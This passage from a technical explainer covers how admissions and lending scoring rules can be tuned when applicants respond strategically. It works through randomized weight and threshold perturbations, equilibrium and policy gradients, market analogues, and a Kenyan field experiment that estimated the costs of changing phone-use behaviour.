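
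A college can check its choice of b by giving half of its applicants changes of size b and the other half changes of size 2b. If the two halves produce clearly different coefficients, 2b is too large, and b may be too. This check takes no extra years, unlike the corresponding check for deployments.

Centring each feature near the threshold makes the experiment disrupt admissions less, without changing the policy gradient it helps to estimate. Increasing the weight on a test by 0.1 adds 60 points to the score of someone who got 600, but adds far less if the weight applies to the difference from a typical result. In the example, the college could score applicants on their test result minus 1.05, which leaves the ranking unchanged when everyone has the same weights. With b at 0.1, it would then admit 22.5 percent of applicants with the higher weight and 17.5 percent of those with the lower one,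 instead of 33 and 7 percent, and the average outcome would fall only to 1.797. The estimated model gradient would be 2 instead of 10.4, because holding the threshold fixed means something different for the centred score, and the equilibrium gradient would be −2 instead of −10.4. Their sum, the policy gradient, would still be zero.

### Several weights and correlated features

Students with high test scores usually have good grades too, which makes it hard to tell which of the two matters in an ordinary regression of outcomes on features. Here the explanatory variables are the signs, which the college draws independently, so the matrix Σ ζᵢζᵢ′/n tends to the identity however closely the features are related. The inverse in the formula removes any chance correlation between the signs. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* similarly describes small random price changes as an ideal instrumental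 variable, a source of variation in prices that is unrelated to anything else about the people who face them.

We can also estimate all the coefficients from the same applicants. With nine weights, 20,000 applicants in one year give a standard error of 0.07 for each coefficient. Finite differences needed 18 deployments of 10,000 applicants to reach the same precision.

Each coefficient includes the effects of every way applicants respond to a weight. If applicants neglect their grades when they hear that the test counts for more, the coefficient on the test includes the effect of the worse grades. The college needs this total effect to choose its weights, but it cannot tell from the total how easily applicants can change each feature.

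If changing many weights at once would cause too much bias, the college can change only one randomly chosen weight per applicant. With nine weights, only a ninth of the applicants contribute to each coefficient, so the standard error triples, but the bias returns to its value for a single weight. Under the table's assumptions, this design is better if the college can also use a larger b. At the best b for each design, the typical error is 0.11 when the college changes one weight per applicant and 0.15 when it changes all nine. A college considering one particular reform, such as shifting weight from grades to the test, can do better still by moving each applicant's weights toward or away from that reform and estimating a single coefficient.

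### Telling people their weights

Sahoo and Wager suggest telling each applicant that the college will score them by βᵢ instead of β. In its letters, the college might tell one applicant that the test has a weight of 0.52 and another that it has a weight of 0.48. The college has to use these weights when it scores the applications. It also has to send the letters before applicants choose their courses or pay for tutoring, since otherwise the coefficient measures only the effect of the new scoring. A later section covers whether applicants notice and believe such small differences.

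The letters are harder for a college to defend than for a marketplace. Online platforms already charge individual fees, and a small random change in a fee costs the user little. In admissions, the random change can lead to different decisions for two applicants with identical results. With b at 0.1 in the uncentred example, this can happen to every applicant with a raw score between 0.67 and 0.93, about a quarter of the total. With b at 0.01, it can happen to fewer than 3 percent.

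According to *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024), small price experiments usually offer only discounts because sellers feel that customers in them should not be worse off. A college could likewise raise the weight for half of its applicants and leave it alone for the rest. But with a fixed number of places, this makes the rest less likely to get in. In the example, raising the weight by 0.1 for half of the applicants raises the threshold from 1.05 to 1.11. The regression still works, but it measures the model gradient at a weight of 1.05 instead of 1 and at the higher threshold, a shift that symmetric changes avoid.

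The college could also vary the weights for only some of its applicants. Wager and Xu point out that the changes must then be larger to give the same precision. If only a tenth of applicants take part, b has to be about three times as large, which makes the bias ten times as large.

How long the experiment takes depends on how fast people respond. Because the threshold hardly moves, the college doesn't have to wait for it to settle again, and one admissions cycle may be enough. A lender whose borrowers adapt slowly would have to keep each borrower's weights unchanged for years. One person's treatment can also affect later people, as when a customer who joins a queue delays those behind. *Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator* (2025) keeps individual randomization in such settings and truncates the estimate to balance bias against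 variance.

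## Adding the effect that runs through the threshold

Randomizing the weights across applicants lets a college estimate the model gradient, which leaves out the effect of moving the threshold. To estimate that effect, the college needs to know how far the threshold will move and how much the average outcome changes per unit of movement. Sahoo and Wager estimate both in the same experiment by slightly shifting each applicant's threshold as well as their weights.

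### How far the threshold moves

Let Π(β, s, r) be the share of applicants who score above r when they respond to weights β and threshold s. In equilibrium, s and r both equal s(β), and the share above the threshold equals the share of places, k:

Π(β, s(β), s(β)) = k

Since k stays the same when β changes, the derivative of the left side is zero:

∂Π/∂β + (∂Π/∂s + ∂Π/∂r) × ds/dβ = 0

If r rises slightly and reports stay the same, the college loses only the applicants who scored just above it. So ∂Π/∂r is −p, where p is the density of scores at the threshold. Solving for the movement of the threshold gives

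ds/dβ = (∂Π/∂β) / (p − ∂Π/∂s)

The numerator is the *share effect of β*, the additional share of applicants who would clear the old threshold per unit change in β. The college has no room for these additional applicants. The denominator measures how quickly the share above the threshold falls as the threshold rises.

The denominator has two parts because a higher threshold also changes what applicants do. The *share effect of the threshold*, ∂Π/∂s, is the change in the share who clear a given score when applicants hear that the threshold has gone up. The effect is positive if applicants mostly try harder, and the college then has to raise the threshold further to remove the same number of people. If they mostly give up, the effect is negative and a smaller rise is enough.

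We can check the formula on the earlier single-test example. There the share effect of β is 1.3, the density is 1, and applicants ignore the threshold, so ds/dβ is 1.3. This matches the threshold's rise from 1.05 to about 1.063 when the weight went from 1 to 1.01. Applicants at the margin would stay for eight months, so V falls by 8 per unit rise in the threshold. The equilibrium gradient is −8 × 1.3 = −10.4, as before.

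The denominator is positive whenever the noise in applicants' results exceeds the smoothness bound. Let m be the slope of this year's threshold, r, against last year's, s. When s rises by one unit, the share above the old r changes by ∂Π/∂s, and the college offsets this by moving r by (∂Π/∂s)/p. This ratio equals m, so the denominator is p(1 − m). If the noise exceeds the smoothness bound, m is less than 1. If it also exceeds the convergence bound, m is greater than −1, so the denominator lies between 0 and 2p.

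The slope also shows how the threshold gets to its new level. When m is between −1 and 1,

ds/dβ = (∂Π/∂β)/p × (1 + m + m² + …)

The threshold moves by (∂Π/∂β)/p in the first year, before applicants have seen the change. In the second year they react to that move, which adds m times as much, and each later year adds m times the previous year's change. In the earlier example with a variance of 3, m was −0.65. After a small change in β, that college's threshold would overshoot in the first year, and its total change would eventually settle at 61 percent of the first-year move.

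### The experiment

For each applicant, the college draws another random sign, ξᵢ, independent of the signs for the weights. Sahoo and Wager suggest that the college publish last year's threshold and tell each applicant whether it will add a small amount to their score or subtract it. Suppose an applicant learns that the college will deduct 0.2 points. In their model, the chance of admission depends only on the gap between score and threshold, so this applicant behaves as if the threshold were 0.2 higher. The college then makes the deduction, which has the same effect on this applicant's admission as raising the threshold by 0.2.

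With changes of size bₛ, the applicant therefore reacts to s + bₛξᵢ and has to beat r + bₛξᵢ. The average outcome of applicants with a given ξ is

V(β, s + bₛξ, r + bₛξ) = V + bₛξ × (∂V/∂s + ∂V/∂r) + …

A regression of outcomes on the threshold changes therefore recovers the sum of the two derivatives. The college needs only this sum, because s and r move by the same amount between one settled state and the next. The college could estimate ∂V/∂s alone by announcing a deduction without making it, though this would mislead applicants, or ∂V/∂r alone by making a deduction without announcing it.

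The full procedure is as follows:

1. Use the weights β until the threshold settles, and publish it as s.
2. Draw the signs. Tell each applicant their weights βᵢ and their deduction bₛξᵢ, which is a bonus if ξᵢ is −1.
3. Collect the reports Xᵢ, and calculate each applicant's score βᵢ′Xᵢ and adjusted score βᵢ′Xᵢ − bₛξᵢ.
4. Set r at the quantile of the adjusted scores that fills the places, and admit everyone whose adjusted score is above it.
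5. Estimate the density p as the share of adjusted scores within h/2 of r, divided by h.
6. Record the outcome Yᵢ. Also record an indicator Iᵢ, which is 1 if the score before the deduction is above r and 0 otherwise.
7. Run the four regressions in the table below.
8. Divide the share effect of β by p minus the share effect of the threshold. Multiply the result by the outcome effect of the threshold to get the equilibrium gradient, and add the model gradient.

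| Regression | What the coefficient estimates |
|---|---|
| Y on the weight changes | Model gradient, ∂V/∂β |
| Y on the threshold changes | Outcome effect of the threshold, ∂V/∂s + ∂V/∂r |
| I on the weight changes | Share effect of β, ∂Π/∂β |
| I on the threshold changes | Share effect of the threshold, ∂Π/∂s |

The indicator omits the deduction because ∂Π/∂s is the effect of changing the threshold applicants react to while holding fixed the threshold the college applies. The outcome regression must include the deduction to capture the effects of both thresholds.

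One extra sign per applicant is enough, regardless of the number of weights. With nine weights, ∂V/∂β and ∂Π/∂β have nine entries each, but the denominator and the threshold's effect on the outcome are still single numbers.

The changes to the weights and the threshold can differ in size, as long as each regression uses the size of its own change. Sahoo and Wager's simulations use 0.025 for the weights and 0.2 for the threshold, which are similar on the scale of the score. In their simulated admissions, a student who scores 19.5 with nine equal weights of one third has features that average 6.5, so changing one weight by 0.025 typically moves that student's score by about 0.16.

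The estimate in step 5 is a *kernel density estimate* with the simplest kernel, which counts everyone inside the interval equally. With 20,000 applicants, a density of 0.25 and h at 0.1, the interval contains about 500 people, and the standard error is 0.011. Widening the interval to 0.4 halves the standard error. The wider interval causes bias only if the density curves within it, because when the density rises or falls steadily, the excess on one side of r offsets the shortfall on the other.

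The objection to individual weights also applies to the deductions. If the density is 0.25 and bₛ is 0.2, about 10 percent of applicants have scores so close to the threshold that the random sign decides whether they get in.

### An example where the sign reverses

Suppose the experiment gives these estimates:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Model gradient | 0.06 |
| Outcome effect of the threshold | −0.20 |
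| Share effect of β | 0.10 |
| Density at the threshold | 0.25 |
| Share effect of the threshold | 0.05 |

The calculation is then

threshold movement = 0.10 / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.5

equilibrium gradient = −0.20 × 0.5 = −0.10

policy gradient = 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04

The college should lower the weight, even though the model gradient points toward raising it. If the college raised the weight by 0.1, another 1 percent of applicants would clear the old threshold, and the average outcome would rise by 0.006. To get back to its capacity, the college would have to raise the threshold by 0.05, which would lower the average outcome by 0.010.

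It may be easier to see the reason by looking at the value of a place. Each unit rise in the threshold removes 0.20 of the applicants and lowers the average outcome by 0.20, so each place lost this way costs 1. The heavier weight adds 0.06 to the average outcome while admitting 0.10 more applicants, which is only 0.6 per place. The college would be giving up places worth 1 for places worth 0.6. In general,

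policy gradient = model gradient − value of a place × share effect of β

where the value of a place is minus the outcome effect of the threshold, divided by the denominator. In the example with one test, a place is worth eight months, and 10.4 − 8 × 1.3 is zero.

If the college assumed that applicants ignore the threshold, it would estimate the movement as 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 and the policy gradient as −0.02, half the correct size.

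The figure of −0.04 compares settled states. To find the first-year effect, the college needs ∂V/∂r on its own. It could estimate this by comparing the outcomes of applicants just above and just below the threshold and multiplying the difference by −p. If admission raised outcomes at the threshold by 0.9, ∂V/∂r would be −0.225. The threshold moves by 0.4 in the first year, so the first-year effect would be 0.06 − 0.225 × 0.4 = −0.03.

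In Sahoo and Wager's simulated admissions, the model gradient and the equilibrium gradient were similar in size and often had opposite signs, so the policy gradient was much smaller than either. The difference between following the model gradient alone and following the policy gradient was largest when the outcome was the inverse of a student's socioeconomic status. The average outcome was 1.71 with the model gradient and 2.71 with the policy gradient. In the one trial for which they list the weights, the model gradient led to positive weights on all nine features, while the policy gradient led to negative weights on all five grades.

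This makes sense because every admitted student added a positive amount to the average outcome, while rejected students added zero. With the threshold fixed, anything that let more students in looked like an improvement. The correction mattered less in another of the paper's simulations, with ten features, where it raised the average outcome only from 6.12 to 6.15.

### When the denominator is small

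The procedure divides by an estimate, so a small denominator magnifies errors. The table keeps the other four numbers from the example and varies the density. The last column shows what the college would calculate if its density estimate were too low by 0.02.

| Density | Denominator | Threshold movement | Policy gradient | Policy gradient if density is 0.02 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.003 | −0.001 |
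| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.040 | −0.051 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.140 | −0.190 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.00 | −0.340 | −0.607 |
| 0.08 | 0.03 | 3.33 | −0.607 | −1.940 |

The same mistake changes the policy gradient by 0.011 when the density is 0.25 and by 1.33 when it is 0.08, or 120 times as much. Halving the denominator roughly quadruples the effect of a small mistake. At a density of 0.40, the two parts of the policy gradient nearly cancel, so even a small mistake reverses the gradient's sign.

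The table exaggerates how much the true gradient would change, because raising the threshold would also change the average outcome less when fewer applicants are near it. If the value of a place stayed at 1, the equilibrium gradient would be −0.10 in every row. The estimate would still be fragile. With a denominator of 0.03, a density estimate that is 0.02 too low triples the estimated equilibrium gradient, whatever the value of a place.

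The denominator can be small because few applicants score near the threshold, or because m is close to 1, meaning that applicants raise their scores almost as much as the threshold rises. A negative share effect makes the denominator larger. In the earlier example with a variance of 3, the density at the equilibrium is only 0.16, but the denominator is 0.27 because a higher threshold discourages people.

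Rough standard errors show how many applicants the experiment needs. Suppose a million people apply for places for one in five of them, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Let b be 0.1, bₛ be 0.2 and h be 0.1. The standard errors in the main example are then:

- 0.010 for the model gradient
- 0.005 for the outcome effect of the threshold
- 0.004 for the share effect of β
- 0.002 for the share effect of the threshold
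- 0.0016 for the density

If these errors are independent, the standard error of the policy gradient is 0.011. Most of it comes from the model gradient, so adding the equilibrium gradient reduces precision only slightly. With a density of 0.10, the standard error would be 0.028, and most of it would come from the equilibrium gradient.

A college with 20,000 applicants would have standard errors seven times as large. In the main example, its standard error would be 0.079, about twice the size of the policy gradient, and the estimate would have the wrong sign about 31 percent of the time. The college could combine several years of data, use larger changes, or look for a reform with a bigger effect.

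### What the consistency theorem covers

Sahoo and Wager prove that their estimate of the policy gradient converges to the true value as the population grows. The proof makes the same assumptions about applicants as the proof for the model gradient.

The college also has to keep the threshold in the experiment within fixed limits, wide enough to include the equilibrium. The number of rounds it waits has to grow with the population, but more slowly than exponentially. The interval for the density has to shrink, but slowly enough that the number of applicants inside it keeps growing.

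The changes to the weights and thresholds also have to shrink. As with the model gradient, the theorem establishes only that a suitable sequence of sizes exists. The proof constructs one in steps, reducing the size only when the population is large enough to keep the sampling error small at the next smaller size, but it doesn't specify how large the population must be.

The theorem also does not give a rate of convergence, a standard error or a confidence interval. The standard errors above come from the usual approximation for a function of several estimates, which assumes that errors are small compared with the denominator. The approximation is unreliable if the estimated denominator is only one or two standard errors from zero. The estimated denominator could even be negative when the true one is positive, which would reverse the sign of the estimated equilibrium gradient.

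The theorem doesn't cover common shocks. In a year with an unusually hard exam, r falls below s for everyone. The regressions then measure derivatives at a pair of thresholds that doesn't occur in equilibrium, no matter how many people apply.

### The same method in markets

Stronger statistical results are available for markets, where a price takes the place of the threshold. In *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, a treatment changes how much people want to buy or sell, the price adjusts until the market clears, and the new price affects everyone's outcome. For a single good, this indirect effect is

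indirect effect = −(A/B) × C

where A is the effect of the price on outcomes, B is its effect on excess demand, and C is the effect of the treatment on excess demand. Excess demand is demand minus supply.

For a college, excess demand is the share of applicants above the threshold minus the share of places. It changes at the rate ∂Π/∂β as β increases and at the rate ∂Π/∂s − p as the threshold rises. Substituting these rates into the formula gives the equilibrium gradient.

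The experiment similarly assigns the treatment at random and raises or lowers each participant's price by a small random amount. Regressing outcomes and excess demand on the price changes gives A and B, and comparing treated with untreated participants gives C.

This version needs no density estimate, and a college could avoid one in the same way. Let Wᵢ be 1 for applicants the college admits and 0 for the rest. A regression of W on the threshold changes estimates ∂Π/∂s − p, because a deduction affects admission both through the applicant's response and directly. Reversing the sign of the result, which is −0.20 in the main example, gives the denominator. Sahoo and Wager estimate the density instead. Under the assumptions above, the regression gives a standard error of 0.0020, compared with 0.0025 for a denominator built from two estimates, and the college doesn't have to choose h.

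The market theory also limits how quickly the price changes may shrink as the number of participants, n, grows. Their size, b, must be proportional to n^(−α), with α between ¼ and ½. The changes shift the market price by an amount of order b², which becomes negligible compared with ordinary sampling noise only if α exceeds ¼. If α were ½ or more, the effect of the changes would be too small to detect.

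Within this range, the error in the indirect effect is approximately normal, and the paper gives a consistent estimate of its variance, so researchers can calculate confidence intervals. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/(b√n). With α at 0.3, halving it takes 32 times as many participants, compared with four times as many for the direct effect.

A simulation tested these intervals in a market for freelance work with 2,000 participants, half of them suppliers and half buyers. Suppliers' costs of doing a job and buyers' values for a job were both spread evenly between 1 and 2. The treatment was a reminder that raised the chance of a supplier taking a second profitable job from 30 to 70 percent. With the price held fixed, it raised average revenue by an estimated 0.227, which is the direct effect. But the additional supply lowered the price, and this indirect effect was −0.173, so the total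 gain was 0.054. Over 10,000 repetitions, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 95.7 percent of the time for the direct effect and 95.4 percent for the indirect effect.

An institution can also avoid estimating the indirect effect by considering only changes that do not affect the price. The paper derives the best treatment rule of this kind, which treats people whose expected gain exceeds a constant times their effect on excess demand. The constant plays the same role as the value of a place. An ordinary randomized trial provides enough data to estimate the rule.

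The paper applied the rule to a cash transfer programme in Mexico, with land use as a proxy for demand. Targeting the transfers raised estimated agricultural income per person by 2.27 (standard error 0.44) compared with giving them out at random, and land use hardly changed.

A college with several weights can do something similar. Suppose its weight on the test has the values in the main example, and its weight on grades has a model gradient of 0.05 and a share effect of 0.05. Lowering the weight on the test by 0.01 and raising the weight on grades by 0.02 leaves the share above the threshold unchanged, so the threshold does not move. The average outcome rises by 0.02 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 0.06 = 0.0004. The college can learn this by randomizing the weights, without any deductions. It still needs the outcome effect of the threshold to evaluate changes that move the threshold.

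The market results carry over only partly to admissions. Participants in the market model correctly foresee the market-clearing price, while Sahoo and Wager's applicants react to last year's threshold. The market can therefore reach equilibrium at once, but a college has to wait for its threshold to settle, which may never happen.

*Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (Munro, 2025) comes closer to admissions by studying auctions and matching markets that use cutoffs. The method reruns a weighted and slightly perturbed version of the allocation mechanism on data from a single market, and its estimates are asymptotically normal and efficient. But it applies to strategy-proof mechanisms, in which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. It doesn't cover applicants who study harder because last year's cutoff was high, since rerunning the mechanism on their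 old results would miss that response.

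## Estimating the cost of responding and predicting the response

Some institutions can't deploy several models in turn or give different people different weights. They can instead measure how hard each feature is to change, then calculate how people would respond to a model before deploying it. With linear benefits and quadratic costs, people report z + C⁻¹β, so estimates of the raw features z and the cost matrix C are enough to predict the reports under any weights β.

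Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested this approach in a field experiment in Kenya. They report it in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a revision of *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020).

### Using payments to measure costs

An offer of 2 cents for every phone call is a very simple scoring model, with a weight of 2 on calls and zero on everything else. If people respond by making four more calls a week, the cost of changing calls is 2/4 = 0.5. The researchers made random offers of this kind for one behaviour at a time. In week t, person i's behaviour is

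xᵢₜ = zᵢ + aₜ + gᵢC⁻¹βᵢₜ + noise

where βᵢₜ is the offer, aₜ is a change that affects everybody that week, and gᵢ is the person's overall ability to change. Someone with a g of 2 changes every behaviour twice as much as someone with a g of 1. Part of g depends on how skilled people say they are with technology, and the rest, v, varies for reasons the researchers don't observe.

They estimate the pieces in this order:

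1. Estimate each person's raw features from weeks without payments, allowing for the weekly changes.
2. Choose C, and the part of g that depends on technical skill, so that the changes in behaviour left unexplained are unrelated to the payments.
3. For each person, divide the actual change in the paid behaviour by the change that C predicts for someone with a g of 1. Subtracting the part due to technical skill leaves v.

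Step 2 uses *moment conditions*, averages that should be zero if the model is right. For each paid behaviour k and each observed behaviour j, the condition is

average of βₖ × (xⱼ − zⱼ − aⱼ − f × [C⁻¹β]ⱼ) = 0

where f is the part of g due to technical skill. Random assignment justifies this, because people who got a high offer would otherwise have behaved like those who got a low one. Two more conditions require v to average zero and to be unrelated to technical skill.

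With one behaviour and f equal to 1 for everyone, the condition reduces to

1/c = Σ (payment × change) / Σ payment²

Suppose half the participants get 1 cent per call and make 2 more calls, and the other half get 2 cents and make 4.5 more. Then 1/c is (1 × 2 + 2 × 4.5)/(1² + 2²) = 2.2, so the cost c is about 0.45. The 2020 version estimated raw features jointly with costs. The newer version does so only when a scoring model is already in use and there is no data on how anyone behaves without incentives.

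A penalty pulls the estimated responses towards zero, and so pulls the estimated costs towards infinity. When the data contain little evidence that people change a feature in response to the model, the method therefore treats that feature as hard to change and behaves like an ordinary regression.

### Fitting outcomes to anticipated features

The second stage chooses the intercept α and the weights β to minimize the average of

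[y − α − β′(z + gC⁻¹β)]²

An ordinary regression would have only z in the inner brackets. The institution won't know v for the people it scores later, so the method averages this error over random draws from the estimated distribution of v.

Writing ε for the prediction error and x for the anticipated reports, the best weights satisfy

E[xε] = −E[gC⁻¹β × ε]

Refitting an ordinary regression until β stops changing makes the left side zero, which gives a stable model. The right side accounts for the effect of β on behaviour, so solving the whole equation gives the optimal model if the costs are correct.

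For example, suppose there is one feature and the outcome equals its raw value, which has a variance of 1. People's ease of changing the feature, 1/c, has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the raw value. The intercept can remove the average rise in scores, but not the variation in that rise between people, so the mean squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

| Method | Weight | Mean squared error |
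|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the same score | 0 | 1 |
| Regression on data without incentives, with the intercept corrected | 1 | 1 |
| Refit until the weight settles (β + β³ = 1) | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Anticipate the response (β + 2β³ = 1) | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Keeping the original weight is no better than ignoring the feature. Refitting removes most of the error, and anticipating the response removes slightly more.

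In the three-feature simulation from the 2020 version, an ordinary regression had an error of 3,961 once people responded. The robust method reduced the weight on the easily changed feature from 3.0 to 0.5 and had an error of 1.9. When Björkegren and colleagues gave the method wrong costs, doubling the diagonal entries of C and setting all the others to zero, its error rose to 10.8. That is far below 3,961 but slightly worse than giving everyone the average score, since the outcome in this simulation has a variance of about 10.

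The 2025 paper redesigned the simulation and dropped the test with wrong costs. The ordinary regression's error now rises from 0.25 to 4,198, and the robust rule's is 6.9. The robust rule does worse than in 2020 because the simulation now decides by coin toss who can change features easily. In 2020, the people who could do so had high values of the most predictive feature, so their response carried information about the outcome. Under the new robust rule, a person's response adds either 0.2 or 2.1 points to their score, compared with 9 or 91 under the ordinary rule. The intercept corrects for the average of the two amounts, but no one can tell from the reports which group a person is in.

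### The experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide who gets a small loan. The researchers could not legally make loans to participants, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it recorded. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and sent each one a "challenge" every week.

In some weeks people were paid the same whatever they did. In others they got a random offer for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Some offers were negative, so people lost money for each action. The estimates cover 64 of the more than 1,000 behaviours the app recorded.

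Outgoing texts had a cost of 0.035, so a payment of one cent per text would lead a typical person to send about 29 more a week. Outgoing calls had a cost of 0.48, so the same payment per call would lead to about two more a week. People who rated their technical skills as advanced found it 9 percent easier to change their behaviour. With unobserved differences included, people at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

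Individual estimates were imprecise. In a simple regression, paying a cent per text raised the number of texts by 24.5, with a standard error of 16.1. Taken together, though, the payments clearly affected the behaviours they targeted (p < 0.001). About 5.5 percent of the effects on other behaviours were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, close to what chance alone would produce, and the researchers set all the off-diagonal entries of C to zero.

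In the last eight weeks, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned both the characteristic and whether payments followed an ordinary rule or a robust one. Each rule used at most three features. Some people saw the formula and had a calculator to try out different behaviour, while others learned only which characteristic the app was guessing.

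The two rules for income show what the adjustment does. The last two columns give the predicted change in behaviour for someone with a g of 1, calculated by dividing each weight by its cost.

| Feature | Cost | Ordinary weight | Robust weight | Predicted change, ordinary | Predicted change, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 | −11.3 | −3.1 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
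| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

These changes would raise the person's payment by 5.4 shillings under the ordinary rule and 1.2 under the robust one. Most of the difference comes from the robust rule's much smaller weight on texts sent.

The researchers measured error as the typical dollar gap between what the rule paid people and what it would have paid them if the characteristic had been known. The pooled columns cover income and seven other characteristics, including intelligence and marital status.

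| | Income, ordinary | Income, robust | Pooled, ordinary | Pooled, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour without incentives | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Forecast for a disclosed rule | 3.70 | 3.59 | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual, rule hidden | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual, rule disclosed | 3.68 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When people knew the formula, the robust rules had an 11 percent lower error than the ordinary ones across all characteristics (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5 percent, based on only 90 and 74 observations, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). Disclosing an ordinary rule raised its error by 23 percent. Replacing a hidden ordinary rule with a disclosed robust one raised the error by 9.3 percent (standard error 4.2 points), compared with about 8 percent in the 2020 version.

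One concern is that some people had already practised the same behaviours when the researchers paid for each behaviour individually. Leaving these people out makes little difference, with errors of 4.68 for the ordinary rules and 4.11 for the robust ones when disclosed.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that the method avoids damage than that it can find useful information. Even with ten features, phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, so using it lowers the typical error by little more than 1 percent compared with paying everyone the same. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also favoured characteristics for which the two kinds of rule differed. They acknowledge in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that this tends to select cases more sensitive to manipulation.

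They also report mistakes in the rules they deployed. The cost estimates were only a local optimum, and until the last week an error in the code slightly changed the distribution of ability. Measured by the final model itself, the median deployed rule still achieved 90 percent of the improvement the corrected rule would have made. A server failure forced them to discard one week of data.

### How good the forecasts were

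The cost model forecast the robust rules' error closely, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13, but greatly overestimated the ordinary rules' error, at $7.78 against an actual $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding weights that would prompt a large response, and may not need precise cost estimates.

The forecasts depend heavily on v, the unobserved differences in ability. If the researchers leave v out, the model ranks the disclosed rules no better than a forecast that assumes people won't respond at all. If they include too much variation, it ranks them worse. But v is hard to estimate because calculating it involves dividing by a predicted change that is almost zero for many behaviours. In the final version, the researchers multiply the estimates of v by one millionth. They chose this factor by judgement, to reproduce rules close to the ones they had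 already deployed. For those earlier rules, they had used simulations to set a factor high enough to make the robust rules differ from the ordinary ones.

The random payments also provided a test of quadratic costs, which imply that doubling a payment doubles the response. This was approximately true for positive payments, though people seemed to respond less to penalties. The proportionality may not hold for larger payments. One outsider, asked to predict how Kenyans would respond, pointed out that if calls cost 4 cents a minute and the app paid 2 cents a second, a person could call a friend and leave the line open all day. With a constant price per minute, the response would jump from nothing to the maximum once the payment per minute exceeded that price.

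### Cheaper ways to learn about costs

That comment came from a survey in which 158 online workers and 13 experts predicted the effect of the payments. The costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental ones but were still useful. For income, the model's forecast error for a disclosed rule was 3.88 with the ordinary method, 3.64 with the survey costs and 3.59 with the experimental costs. The survey thus provided about four fifths of the predicted gain without paying anyone to change their behaviour. For intelligence, the survey costs provided no gain, and the experimental costs provided only a slight one.

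An institution could also drop the behaviours that are easiest to change from its model. Restricting the ordinary method to the half that were hardest to change gave a forecast error of 3.60 for income, almost as low as the robust rule's. For intelligence, it did slightly worse than using every behaviour, because it removed useful ones. The institution still needs some idea of how hard each behaviour is to change to decide which to drop.

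A lender may see each applicant only once, so it can't compare the same person with and without a payment, but it can compare applicants who got different random offers. The researchers imitated this by using one randomly chosen week per person, and repeated the exercise many times. The average of the estimated costs across these draws had a correlation of 0.9987 with the full-sample estimates. That average uses much more data than a lender would have, so the correlation is limited evidence of how well the method would work for a lender. The estimated effect of technical skill had a standard deviation of 0.98 between draws, compared with a full-sample estimate of −0.083.

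### Modelling the shift without costs

Miller and colleagues' two-stage method assumes that the data shift in proportion to the weights, so that x = z + Aβ, with the same matrix A for everyone. It needs no theory of why people respond. In the first stage, the institution deploys a few randomly chosen models and estimates A by regressing the data on the weights. In the second, it adds the predicted shift to the data and finds the weights with the lowest loss. The linear best response has this form, with A = C⁻¹, when everyone has the same costs.

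In the earlier example, where the loss was β times the data, two deployments are enough. The average of the data was β + 0.5, so deployments at β = −1 and β = 1 give averages of −0.5 and 1.5. The line through these points is exactly β + 0.5, and minimizing the average loss, β(β + 0.5), gives the optimum of β = −0.25.

Now suppose that the true average is 0.5 + β + 0.5β². The same deployments, at −1 and 1, give averages of 0 and 2, and a straight line through them leads to a weight of −0.5, whereas the best weight is −0.33. Collecting more data at −1 and 1 would only produce the same line. Deployments at −0.5 and 0, which are closer to the optimum, would produce a line that gives −0.33. An institution's choice of which weights to deploy can therefore matter more than how many people it observes.

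This is an example of *plug-in optimization*, in which an institution fits a model of the response and then optimizes as if that model were true. Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues (2025), in *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction*, cite a result by Lin and Zrnic on how much this can cost:

excess loss ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

The factor of 2 comes from adding two prediction errors. If every model's predicted loss is within e of its true loss, the chosen model may be up to e worse than predicted and the best model up to e better, so the gap between their true losses is at most 2e. Statistical error shrinks as the institution collects more data, but misspecification error remains. The bound is often loose. In the curved example, e is 0.19 for deployments at −1 and 1, so the bound is 0.38, while the actual excess loss is about 0.012.

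The excess can also be large. Bracale and colleagues consider a regression in which the analyst assumes that every feature has a cost of 1. With one feature and an original weight of 1, the analyst chooses a new weight of 0.59. If the true cost is 0.1, the error beyond what is unavoidable is 12.3, compared with 1 for scoring everybody zero. An intercept, which their example lacks, would remove a rise in scores that everyone shares. But an analyst who underestimates how much people differ in ease gets the same result even with one. If the standard deviation of ease in the one-feature table above were 10 instead of 1, the error at a weight of 0.59 would also be 12.3.

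### Inferring costs from data before and after a model

An institution may have data from before and after it introduced a model, but no record linking the same people across the two periods. Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues estimate costs from such data. They assume that the institution knows the benefit B(x) that people get from reporting x, and that the cost comes from a single convex function h:

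cost of moving from z to x = h(x) − h(z) − ∇h(z)′(x − z)

A quadratic h gives the quadratic cost used so far. At the best response, the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, so

∇h(x) − ∇B(x) = ∇h(z)

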